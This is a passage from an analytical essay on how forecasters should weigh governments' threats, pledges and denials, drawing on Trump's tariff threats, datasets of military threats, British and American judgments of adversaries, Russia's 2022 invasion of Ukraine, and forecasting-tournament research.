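Investors learned to discount tariff announcements. Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues fitted an economic model to movements in currencies, shares and interest rates around tariff news, and estimated that markets priced announced tariffs as largely temporary, which amounts to giving full implementation a low probability. Price movements also depended on how an announcement compared with expectations. On days when both the announced tariff and market uncertainty rose, US shares fell by a little over half a percent on average. When the tariff rose but uncertainty fell, shares rose by about three-quarters of a percent, even though these tariff increases were larger on average, at about 13 points compared with fewer than 10. The researchers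 explain that on those days a widely feared tariff had turned out smaller, later or clearer than markets had priced in.

Foreign governments have adapted as well. Reinsch writes that they panicked in April 2025 but now often sign loosely worded deals, let Trump declare victory and then delay. A government that doubts a threat is more likely to refuse, and Trump must then either impose the tariff or visibly back down, where earlier he might have won a concession. The share of threats he carries out can therefore change even if he is as willing to impose tariffs as before. Markets reacted calmly when he announced 50% tariffs on Canada in July, which he then imposed.

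### Why a low rate does not show bluffing

If the target of a conditional threat gives in, the speaker has no reason to carry out the threat. Suppose a government makes 100 threats. Fifty targets give in, and the government punishes 30 of the 50 that refuse. It has carried out only 30% of its threats, which makes it look like a habitual bluffer, but it has punished 60% of the targets that refused.

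The same overall rate can come from governments that behave very differently.

| Targets that give way | Targets that refuse | Refusers punished | Threats carried out | Rate against refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 100% |

The government in the bottom row never bluffs. Before the target replies, the right forecast for all three governments is 30%. After the target refuses, the right forecast ranges from 30% to 100% depending on the government, and forecasters can't work it out from the overall rate.

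The quarter in Bloomberg's tally has the same problem. If no target gave way in the 21 or so cases that Trump withdrew or left pending, he carried out about 12 of 33 threats, or 36%, leaving aside the cases in between. If ten of those targets gave way, he carried out about 12 of 23, or 52%. Trump sometimes declared a win when he withdrew a threat, but he could do that whether or not the target had given way. A better test is whether the target did something it wasn't already going to do.

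In some cases, it is fairly clear whether an unexecuted threat worked or was simply not followed through. In March 2025 Trump threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits unless the EU removed a planned 50% tariff on American whisky. The EU postponed its tariff, and Trump never imposed his. The threat seems to have worked, though the EU had other reasons to avoid a trade war. Trump also announced a 100% tariff on foreign films in May and again in September, but he made no demands, so no government could have prevented it by giving way. He had not imposed it by the end of the year, which counts as a plain failure to follow through.

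The extreme threats that were walked back are harder to interpret. A very high tariff does more harm to both countries, so the president has more reason to drop it and the target has more reason to offer concessions. Either way, the tariff is unlikely to take effect in full, so a forecaster asked only whether it will doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The explanation matters once the target has publicly refused to make concessions, because then only the president's reluctance can still stop the tariff.

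Giving way doesn't always protect the target. Britain made modest concessions in 2025 in return for a 10% tariff rate, and the Trump administration soon began to go back on the deal over Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that coercion needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat, and that scholars have neglected the promise. In the invented example, if the government also punished 10% of the targets that gave way, that would add five cases and raise the overall rate to 35%. A forecast that multiplies the chance of refusal by the chance of follow-through therefore needs a second term:

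chance of the act = (chance of refusal × chance of punishment after refusal) + (chance of giving way × chance of punishment anyway)

For the car tariff that Trump has set for 1 January 2027, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that Canada reaches a deal in time, a 35% chance that the tariff starts on that date if it doesn't, and a 4% chance that it starts despite a deal. Together these give about a 20% chance that the tariff starts on schedule. The inputs are guesses, but they show why the talks matter. If the talks collapsed in mid-December, the forecast would rise to at least 35% even if Trump said nothing new.

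### Military threats

The most careful dataset on threats of force is in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011). A compellent threat is meant to make another state change something, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to stop it from acting. The dataset contains 210 cases in which a state explicitly demanded a material change and threatened military force if the target refused. It excludes vague demands, threats between countries already at war and threats against rebel groups. A state threatening two others counts as two cases.

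Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases (41%). The other 59% include wars, partial concessions and threats that the challenger dropped, so the 41% can't be compared directly with the quarter in Bloomberg's tally.

Sechser's dataset includes threats that now look insincere, because their insincerity was often not obvious at the time. That makes it more useful to forecasters, who have to judge threats without hindsight. Some governments are only testing whether the target will give way and don't plan to fight. Others plan to attack whatever the target says, as some scholars believe the United States did with Iraq in 2003. Austria made harsh demands on Serbia in 1914 in the hope that Serbia would refuse and give it a pretext for war. Forecasters should therefore ask whether the speaker would be pleased if the target accepted. If not, the threat is strong evidence that an attack is coming,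 and the target's reply hardly matters.

Threats accompanied by a demonstration of force, meaning that the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, succeeded in 50% of cases, compared with 12.5% for threats without one. The absence of a demonstration is much more informative to a forecaster than its presence, because most governments that threaten force move some troops. Challengers demonstrated force in 81 of the 87 successes and 81 of the 123 failures, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. They made no demonstration in 7% of the successes and 34% of the failures, a ratio of about 0.2. The comparison doesn't prove that the troops caused the concessions, since governments that mobilise may also care more about the dispute.

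Sechser found no sign that democracies make more effective threats. Democracies' threats succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% for other governments, a difference well within chance. This casts doubt on the theory that leaders are more believable when voters can punish them. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the older evidence for that theory and found that the most commonly used datasets contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. When they tested the theory on Sechser's 210 cases, democracies again did no better.

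Stronger challengers succeeded less often. Those that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded in 36% of cases, compared with 60% for those that spent less. Nuclear powers that threatened states without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases. Sechser argues that targets have more reason to resist a powerful challenger because they worry about their reputation and about further demands. This fits the argument about assurances, since a weak state can't easily hold a strong one to a promise of restraint.

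Another explanation is that these threats are a selected group. A weak state that is willing to give way to a nuclear power may do so before it is threatened, so explicit threats go mostly to states that are ready to resist. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that the debate over whether nuclear threats work is misleading because scholars haven't taken enough account of this kind of selection. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how useful military power is, but less so for a forecaster looking at an explicit threat, because that threat has been through the same selection as those in the dataset.

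War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the United States has always carried out its compellent threats, but that its targets gave way in 55% of the Cold War crises involving such threats and only 25% of those since. If both findings are right, the chance that such a threat would end in American military action was about 45% during the Cold War and 75% afterwards. The threats became better predictors of force because they succeeded less often. The percentages are imprecise because there have been few such crises, and "always" depends on which warnings count as threats. Trump has carried out a much smaller share of his tariff threats, probably because they are so easy to make and postpone.

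Records of economic sanctions have a selection problem too. The political scientists Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi compiled more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005 in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions. Earlier collections consisted mainly of imposed sanctions, so they missed many cases in which the threat alone had worked. Anyone relying on them would see mostly targets that had already decided to resist, and would conclude that economic pressure rarely works. Tallies of tariff threats have nearly the opposite bias, because they include the threats that worked but group them with bluffs.

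### Peace agreements and investment pledges

When a civil war ends in an agreement, both sides promise steps such as disarming fighters or sharing power. Prorok and Cil (2022), in *Cheap talk or costly commitment?*, compared public statements by government and rebel leaders with each side's progress in carrying out agreements between 1989 and 2014. Governments and rebel groups whose leaders had publicly committed to peace were significantly more likely to make progress. This also held for difficult provisions, for agreements at high risk from groups trying to wreck them, and when the other side wasn't doing its part.

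Prorok and Cil think that public commitments constrain leaders because followers and voters will hold them to what they have said. But leaders who intend to keep an agreement may simply be more willing to praise it in public. Prorok and Cil tried to allow for this, and their result held. As with promises in the laboratory, which explanation is right matters more to a mediator trying to extract a commitment than to a forecaster.

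Their opening case is from Angola. Months after the government and the rebel movement UNITA agreed to the Lusaka Protocol in 1994, the American envoy Paul Hare kept asking UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, to support it clearly in public. UNITA had officially endorsed the agreement and given peacekeepers better access to its territory, which demanded more of it than a speech would have. Hare still thought a personal statement from Savimbi would remove doubts about UNITA. The country returned to full-scale war in 1998. One case can't establish much, but Savimbi's reluctance was probably worth noticing, because a leader who meant to keep the agreement could easily have made the statement.

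Commercial pledges between governments have a weaker record so far. Eleven of the 19 trading partners that signed deals with Trump for lower tariffs promised to invest in strategic American industries. A year after the April 2025 tariffs, Japan had announced projects worth $109 billion of the $550 billion it had promised. South Korea, which had promised $350 billion, had passed a law to set up a corporation to manage the money. Few of the others had announced anything tangible. Japan and South Korea had also signed memoranda under which the United States could restore higher tariffs if they didn't invest, which may explain why they did more than the others. Both signalled that they would continue even after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs they had been trying to reduce.

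Forecasters should treat company plans with similar caution. In September 2025 the consulting firm KPMG found that 63% of 300 senior American executives were considering moving production to the United States, but only 10% were acting on it. In its 2026 survey, 26% were planning or carrying out a move, and most of the companies expected it to take between one and three years. Spending on factory construction fell from $230.9 billion in January 2025 to $196.2 billion a year later. Some of the pledged factories may still be built, since large projects take years to begin, but forecasters should have based their 2026 forecasts on the spending figures.

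Predictions of agreements were less reliable than pledges. When Trump paused the tariffs in April 2025, his adviser Peter Navarro said 90 deals in 90 days were possible. The administration completed two by the deadline and 17 within a year. After a deal, other governments have sometimes said they never agreed to what Trump had announced.

### Denials

Most denials are accurate, because most of the things people ask governments about don't happen. Suppose there are 1,000 tense moments between neighbouring countries, 20 of which lead to an invasion, and every government denies planning one. The denials are true 98% of the time, but their likelihood ratio is 1, because the governments that invade issue the same denials as those that don't. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian officials denied that it would.

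Tariff threats are usually not carried out, but they are more informative than the denials. Suppose that 5% of US trading partners would face a large new tariff in a given period, whether or not Trump had threatened one, and that he carries out a quarter of his threats. A threat then raises the forecast from 5% to 25%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 6. Ranking statements by how often they come true would put the denials, which are almost always true but give the forecaster no information, above the threats.

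Election pledges fall between the two, with a fairly high follow-through rate and a modest likelihood ratio. Pledges to keep things as they are come closer to denials, because governments mostly leave things unchanged even when they haven't promised to.

A refusal to rule out an invasion can be more useful to forecasters than a denial. Suppose that 5% of the peaceful governments refuse, perhaps because they want to keep the neighbour nervous, and that 20% of the attackers refuse because they don't want to be caught in a lie. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the forecast probability of an invasion from 2% to about 8%.

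## How officials and experts have read adversaries' intentions

Officials judging a foreign leader's assurances rarely have time to count the earlier ones. Their papers usually stay secret for decades, but once archives open, researchers can see what evidence they used and compare the officials' conclusions with what happened.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) examines how officials decided whether an adversary was expansionist, opportunistic (wanting gains but unwilling to sacrifice much for them) or content with the status quo. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: Britain and Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration and the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the Reagan administration and the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1988.

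### Three accounts of what observers notice

In the behaviour account, observers ignore statements that are easy to make and watch actions that take real commitment, such as sending troops abroad, bringing them home or signing an arms treaty. In the capabilities account, they watch the adversary's weapons, because a state building up its forces may be planning to use them. In Yarhi-Milo's own account, selective attention, people in different jobs notice different things. Leaders start from what they already believe and give extra weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of people they have met. Intelligence agencies rely on the evidence they know best, usually a count of the other side's forces.

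Observers who judge by behaviour should change their opinions when the adversary signs an arms treaty, and those who judge by capabilities should change theirs when it scraps the weapons. The selective attention explanation is easier to confirm than these two because it fits cases where some officials change their minds and others don't. But it also predicts that leaders and agencies will use different evidence, and Yarhi-Milo's documents support this prediction.

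### Britain and Hitler

Sir Robert Vansittart, the most senior official at the British Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to change the map of eastern Europe soon. Much of his evidence came from what Germans said and wrote, including Hitler's writings and daily German speeches and broadcasts. He urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves".

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler assured him that he didn't want the rest of the country. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some cabinet members pointed to promises Hitler had already broken. That winter, intelligence reports suggested that Hitler was considering an attack in the west, but Chamberlain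 preferred the view of his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, who relied on Hitler's assurances. In March 1939 Germany invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia.

Vansittart was much closer to the truth, and the theory of cheap talk helps explain why. Hitler wanted Chamberlain to believe his aims were limited whether or not they were, so his private assurances had a likelihood ratio close to 1. His aggressive language at home alarmed the foreigners he was trying to reassure, so he had some reason to avoid it if he didn't mean it. Alexander Cadogan, who had succeeded Vansittart, admitted in 1939 that it was turning out "as Van predicted and as I never believed it would".

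In July 1937 Henderson wrote that he would doubt Germany's intentions towards Britain if it went back on a 1935 agreement limiting the size of its navy. Saying in advance what would change your mind is good practice for a forecaster, but Henderson's test came too late. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, after he had taken Austria and most of Czechoslovakia.

The British Chiefs of Staff rarely discussed Hitler's aims, since the Foreign Office handled political intelligence. When they did, they reasoned from German rearmament. In late 1937 they thought German generals would not consider their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40, which was about right. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany wouldn't be ready for war before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939. Counting divisions shows when an army would meet the observer's standard of readiness,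 but its government may accept a lower one.

### Carter, Reagan and the Soviet Union

President Carter's advisers drew different conclusions from the same Soviet acts. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia in early 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw opportunism. Vance kept to that view after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and thought its motives there were mainly defensive. Carter now accepted Brzezinski's view. After meeting the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June, Carter had felt that they understood each other, and he took Brezhnev's justification for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence.

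Officials can disagree in this way without any of them being biased. Suppose that before the invasion Brzezinski put the chance of Soviet expansionism at 60% and Vance put it at 20%, and that both thought an expansionist Soviet Union was three times as likely to invade as an opportunistic one. After the invasion, Brzezinski should have raised his estimate to 82% and Vance to 43%. Either would be biased if he gave evidence less weight because he disliked it.

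It is hard to say who was right. Soviet troops went no further than Afghanistan and left in 1989, which fits Vance's reading. But Carter warned Moscow against interfering with American interests in the Middle East, and his warning may have had some effect.

Ronald Reagan began his second term convinced that Soviet aims were expansionist, and ended it calling Mikhail Gorbachev a friend. He changed his mind partly because Gorbachev took difficult steps. Gorbachev accepted a treaty that cut Soviet missiles more than American ones, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. But Reagan also cited his impressions from four summits, and he was struck when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, a small concession for the Soviet Union. George Shultz, his secretary of state, trusted a private assurance in September 1987 that Soviet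 troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. The withdrawal, which the CIA hadn't foreseen, began the following April.

Caspar Weinberger, the former secretary of defence, wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. It isn't clear what would have persuaded him otherwise. Someone who gives every reassuring act a likelihood ratio of 1, treating it as equally likely whether or not the adversary is aggressive, can't learn from such acts that he is wrong.

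US intelligence agencies also lagged behind Reagan and Shultz. They treated Gorbachev's offers as tactics in their joint estimates and didn't revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. In an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on western Europe. The agencies had overestimated Soviet forces, which made the Soviet Union look more hostile than it was. Yarhi-Milo also found that their reasoning was circular. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

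Reagan and Chamberlain both trusted their personal impressions of an adversary, which turned out well for Reagan with Gorbachev but badly for Chamberlain with Hitler. Lord Halifax, later Chamberlain's foreign secretary, met Hitler in November 1937 and told the cabinet that the Germans had "no policy of immediate adventure". Germany annexed Austria four months later. Gorbachev backed up what he told Reagan with a series of acts that required real sacrifice, and Hitler did not do the same for Chamberlain. A good meeting without such acts should hardly change a forecast.

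Yarhi-Milo herself doesn't judge who was right, because that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended. These verdicts rest on later events and on only three cases, each of a Western democracy studying a dictatorship.

### Private messages in the Berlin crisis

In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and the dispute lasted almost five years. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) digitised over 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis, which recorded Soviet public and private statements and the White House's evaluations of Soviet resolve. They used statistical learning to estimate how much Soviet statements and material actions affected those evaluations. Material actions had the most influence, and private statements had more than public ones.

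This fits poorly with the theory of audience costs, which favours public threats. Katagiri and Min argue that policymakers receive so much information that they struggle to find the real signals. Public statements are noisier, while private messages are more precise even though they cost nothing to send. Framel (2023) studied the Cuban missile crisis in *Assessing Credibility* and found that private signals sometimes mattered there too, but differed little from the public ones.

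Private statements can strongly influence officials without being accurate, as Hitler's did with Chamberlain. Katagiri and Min's result is most useful as a warning to outsiders, who usually see only the noisier public statements. In the winter of 2021–22 the US government reduced outsiders' disadvantage by publishing what its intelligence agencies believed about Russia.

### Russia's words and deeds before February 2022

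Russia's public statements about Ukraine pointed in several directions. In July 2021 Vladimir Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. The essay stated a grievance without announcing any action. In December he demanded guarantees that NATO would not expand eastwards, which President Biden declined to give. Meanwhile Russian diplomats at the United Nations said that Russia "never planned, never did, and is never going to" invade unless Ukraine or somebody else provoked it, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?*

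Forecasters would have learned almost nothing from a flat denial, but Russia's denial had a condition attached, and Russia could decide for itself when that condition had been met. In mid-February Putin claimed that genocide was taking place in the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine where Russia backed separatists, and Russian media reported a thwarted terrorist attack there. A government that means to stay out has little reason to claim that it has been provoked, so forecasters should have given these claims far more weight than the denial.

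Putin's demands were a conditional threat, and NATO was very unlikely to accept them. After NATO refused the main ones in January, the forecast depended almost entirely on whether Putin would carry out the threat.

The troops massed at the border were not enough to show whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Russia had moved large forces there in the spring of 2021 without invading, and a bluff would also require troops. The smaller preparations were more informative. Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, told 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers charity with a podcast, that Russia was bringing up blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts. He thought that if this was a bluff, it was a very good one. Foreign governments may notice such details, but a bluffer gains much less from them than from a column of tanks.

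By mid-February American officials were saying that Russia would attack, and Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided. Many people distrusted these warnings, often because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The commentator Richard Hanania, who usually shares that scepticism, noticed that some of his friends rejected evidence because of who had provided it. They could have checked much of it, since commercial satellites were photographing the troops. The United States also moved its embassy's operations out of Kyiv, and at least 34 countries told their citizens to leave Ukraine.

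Russia then claimed to be withdrawing some units. Outsiders could check this claim, so it was no longer cheap talk in the strict sense. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said there had been no meaningful pullback, and some units seemed to have moved closer to the border. A false claim of withdrawal is evidence that a government plans to attack, since one that wanted to calm the crisis could have withdrawn its units.

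### What forecasters expected

Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities, opened a question on 11 December 2021 about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the community's forecast on five dates. Hanania recorded it on other dates alongside his own forecast, and the table's community figures for 2, 16 and 21 February come from his log. The table also shows each community forecast's Brier score, given that Russia invaded on 24 February.

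| Date | Metaculus community | Hanania | Brier score of the community forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | | 0.42 |
| 18 January | 52% | | 0.23 |
| 2 February | 49% | 65% | 0.26 |
| 12 February | 65% | | 0.12 |
| 16 February | 60% | 78% | 0.16 |
| 19 February | 75% | 90% | 0.06 |
| 21 February | 83% | 95% | 0.03 |
| 22 February | 89% | | 0.01 |

The forecast rose overall but fell twice. The second fall, from 65% to 60%, came at about the time Russia claimed to be withdrawing troops. That week, Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus listed this among the signs against an invasion. If the claim caused the fall, it briefly swayed some forecasters.

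Converting the percentages to odds shows how much weight the forecasters gave to the evidence as it arrived. The odds of an invasion rose by a factor of 2.8 between 12 December and 16 February, then by a factor of 5.4 over the next six days. Putin's essay and his demands on NATO were public before the question was a week old, so the late rise must have come from newer evidence, such as units moving into attack positions.

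Forecasters on Metaculus were well ahead of many commentators in predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they weren't early. Their baseline score on *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) was −6.1, below the zero they would have scored by answering 50% throughout. In mid-February, a second Metaculus forecast that gave more weight to people with good track records stood at 65%, when the plain median was 79%. Traders with money at stake were no quicker. A market on Insight Prediction stood at only 78% on the eve of the invasion, and one large buyer held most of the "No" shares, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

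Clay Graubard, who ran a forecasting website, put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 62% by about 1 January 2022. He lowered his forecast during that month's talks between Russia and the United States, then raised it to 88% at the start of February. He told 80,000 Hours that he had begun with a theory of what each side wanted and what it would sacrifice to get it. He then watched for the few events that could prevent a war, such as Western security concessions or Ukraine accepting self-rule for the separatist regions, but none of them happened. Towards the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on this one question, which few forecasters can do.

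### Why many experts were wrong

Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed what scholars and policy analysts wrote between late 2021 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most thought an invasion on that scale improbable, and a great many argued that it would do Russia too much harm. They expected it to bring a long war, severe sanctions and isolation, which would weaken Putin's hold on power. Driedger and Polianskii had also thought an invasion unlikely, for largely the same reason.

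The analysts were right about the costs, and Russia's leaders had access to plenty of information about them. Driedger and Polianskii think Russia's leaders were more willing to take risks than analysts assumed and too sure of a good outcome. Officials who later defected described a culture in which subordinates told the Kremlin what it wanted to hear. The government also left large reserves in Western institutions, where other countries froze them soon after the invasion.

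Suppose Putin valued success in Ukraine at 100 and failure at -150. An analyst who puts the chance of success at 40% calculates an expected loss of 50 and predicts that Putin won't attack. If Putin puts the chance at 80%, he expects to gain 50 and attacks. Both weigh gains against losses, but the analyst wrongly assumes that Putin shares the analyst's estimate of the odds, a mistake intelligence officers call mirror imaging. De Neufville said he had made this mistake in January, when he reasoned that an invasion didn't make sense and so probably wouldn't happen.

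The remedy is to assign probabilities to what the leader might believe. A forecaster might have thought there was an even chance that Putin expected a quick victory, and that the chance of an attack was 90% if he did and 10% if he didn't. That forecaster would have put the overall chance of an attack at 50%. A forecaster certain that Putin understood the difficulty of the war would have put it at 10%.

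Hanania gave high odds of a Russian invasion partly because he expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. He was wrong about Ukraine, but Putin seems to have made the same mistake, so Hanania's error led him to the right forecast. Many specialists also overrated the Russian army. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, calls this a large and consequential analytic failure, although analysts had foreseen the attack itself. For a question about what a leader will do, the leader's estimate of his army's strength matters more than its actual strength.

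Western statements were misleading as well. Before the invasion, American and European officials were finalising sanctions that didn't include cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. Soon after it began, Western governments cut off several Russian banks. Sanctions since 2014 had largely spared Russian oil and gas. Anyone who judged the West by its words and past behaviour would have expected a milder response, as Russian leaders seem to have done.

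Driedger and Polianskii surveyed the most prominent accounts, mostly in English, so their sample can't show what share of all experts were wrong. Experts look better in a poll of international relations scholars that opened in mid-December 2021. In it, 56% expected Russia to use force against Ukraine's military or in new territory within a year, 20% didn't and the rest didn't know, though a small operation would have counted as well as a full invasion. Some of the forecasters who doubted that Russia would invade also stated their assumptions. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, expected the consequences at home to deter Putin only if Putin understood them. Readers could have used that condition to judge when to abandon the forecast.

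### What one invasion can't show

The invasion shows that a government can issue denials until shortly before it attacks, and that its preparations can be a better guide than its words. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether a forecaster who gave 40% in January was wrong. Because the invasion happened, the highest forecasts also score best. Hanania's forecasts scored better than the crowd's on every date for which the table gives both, but so would the forecasts of someone who says 95% about every crisis.

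The successful American warnings should be treated with the same caution. The essay *Predicting a global catastrophe* drew general lessons from the invasion, and a commenter replied that anyone doing so should also count the warnings that did not come true, such as those about Iraqi weapons. Such a count would be difficult because a published warning may prevent the attack it predicts. If Putin had called off the invasion because the United States had exposed his plans, many people would have counted the warning as a false alarm.

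Putin's essay is now the obvious statement to quote because it seems to explain his invasion of Ukraine. But forecasters in December 2021 had the essay, the denials and the demands on NATO, and by February they also had the claims of withdrawal. If Putin had sent the troops home, commentators could have quoted the denials and said he had been honest. Suppose a leader makes ten statements, and each has an independent 30% chance of sounding like a warning of war, whatever the leader plans. The chance that at least one does is 97%, so after almost any war someone will be able to find a statement that seems to have predicted it.

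To judge how strongly the essay pointed to an invasion, a researcher would have to compare how often leaders invade after denying that a neighbour is a real nation with how often comparable leaders invade without such a denial. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, so any likelihood ratio for the essay is a guess. A forecaster can still use the essay more narrowly, as a sign that Putin might value control of Ukraine far more than outside analysts assumed. That is a reason to distrust a forecast built on the analysts' estimate of what the war was worth to him.

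## What forecasting tournaments and prediction markets show

One invasion gives only one outcome to score, but forecasting tournaments collect thousands of forecasts on hundreds of questions. The best known is the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for a competition that the US government funded from 2010. Research teams competed to find the best ways to collect and combine probabilities of world events, and Tetlock and Mellers's team won.

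Tetlock and Mellers trained some of their volunteers in probability and put some into teams. The combined forecasts of all the volunteers were more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts who could see classified information. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) analyses 694,442 of the project's forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions.

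The most accurate volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, usually started from a base rate and then revised their forecasts often, in small steps. According to research that Martin reviews, the best predictor of a person's accuracy is their record on earlier questions, followed by how close they stay to the crowd's forecast and how often they update. Tests of subject knowledge are the weakest predictor.

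Most official statements justify only small updates. A statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise a forecast of 20% only to 27%. Forecasters also need to update when nobody says anything. Suppose a minister announces a ban, and a forecaster gives it a 40% chance of taking effect within 60 days. Assuming a constant daily chance, if the ban has not taken effect, the forecast should fall to about 23% after 30 days and 8% after 50, even if the minister says nothing more.

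One of the project's questions was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by 31 December 2011. The European Commission recommended candidacy that October, but EU leaders put off the decision in December and granted candidacy the following March. A forecaster who expected EU leaders to follow the recommendation by the deadline would have been right about the decision but wrong about its timing.

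The project's data don't record whether an official had made a statement about each question. They show which habits make forecasters accurate, but not how much weight those forecasters gave to such statements.

### When a crowd hears the same speech

Individual forecasters tend to be too sure of themselves. When volunteers in the Good Judgment Project gave an outcome a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time. The average of many forecasts is too cautious, so researchers push it away from 50%. The method Martin uses raises the odds to the power of 1.5, which turns an average of 70% into 78%.

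The correction works because different people know different things. Suppose a question starts at 50%, and two forecasters each find a separate clue that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but anyone who had both clues would be at 84%. If both forecasters instead moved to 70% because they heard the same presidential speech, the right forecast is still 70%, and moving the average further from 50% would count the speech twice. A forecaster who combines other people's probabilities should therefore correct them less when most of those probabilities are based on a single public statement.

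### Which questions experts can answer decades ahead

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely events were over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He could not finish scoring their forecasts until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results for the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period grew longer on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts.

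A plausible explanation is that a nuclear programme takes years and needs reactors or centrifuges, which specialists know how to look for, whereas borders often change after a state collapses, and few governments plan such a collapse. But the samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and Tetlock and colleagues present the study mainly as a reason to do better ones.

An older result from the same research programme matters more for stated intentions. When forecasting changes of leader, economic indicators and policy changes one to five years ahead, experts had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates. Presidents and ministers announce policy changes, and the experts presumably knew about the announcements but gained little advantage from them. A specialist's reading of a statement is therefore a weak reason to move far from the base rate.

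The study also tested whether people combine yearly risks correctly. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Some people average the yearly figures and answer 1%, while others add them up and answer 100%. The same arithmetic applies to a threat that a government repeats for decades. If it has a 2% chance of acting in any year, the chance that it acts within 25 years is about 40%, even though a forecaster who predicts each year that it won't act will nearly always be right.

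### How sure national security officials are

National security professionals are even more overconfident than the volunteers. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending military colleges. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 58% of the time.

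Friedman compares them with the Good Judgment Project's volunteers and with a group of 775 people recruited online.

| Stated probability | True or happened: Good Judgment Project | True: officials | True: online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| 95% | 85% | 62% | 55% |

The groups didn't all answer the same questions, so the gap between the volunteers and the officials is only approximate. The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only 2,546 of the judgements were forecasts, but the officials were even more overconfident on those.

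Officials also leaned towards believing whatever a question described. Friedman asked half of one group to estimate the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average and exceeded 100% on 244. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false. A threat may have the same effect, because it gives the listener a specific event to imagine. If so, an official who has just heard a threat is likely to start with too high an estimate of the chance that it will be carried out.

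Some officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who hadn't, but still worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

These were quick answers to a survey. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made in their normal work and found the analysts underconfident. Friedman's advice that officials treat an intuition of 90% as closer to 60% is sensible for a first reaction to a threat, but a forecaster shouldn't apply the same discount to a finished intelligence assessment.

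### Whether markets overprice dramatic events

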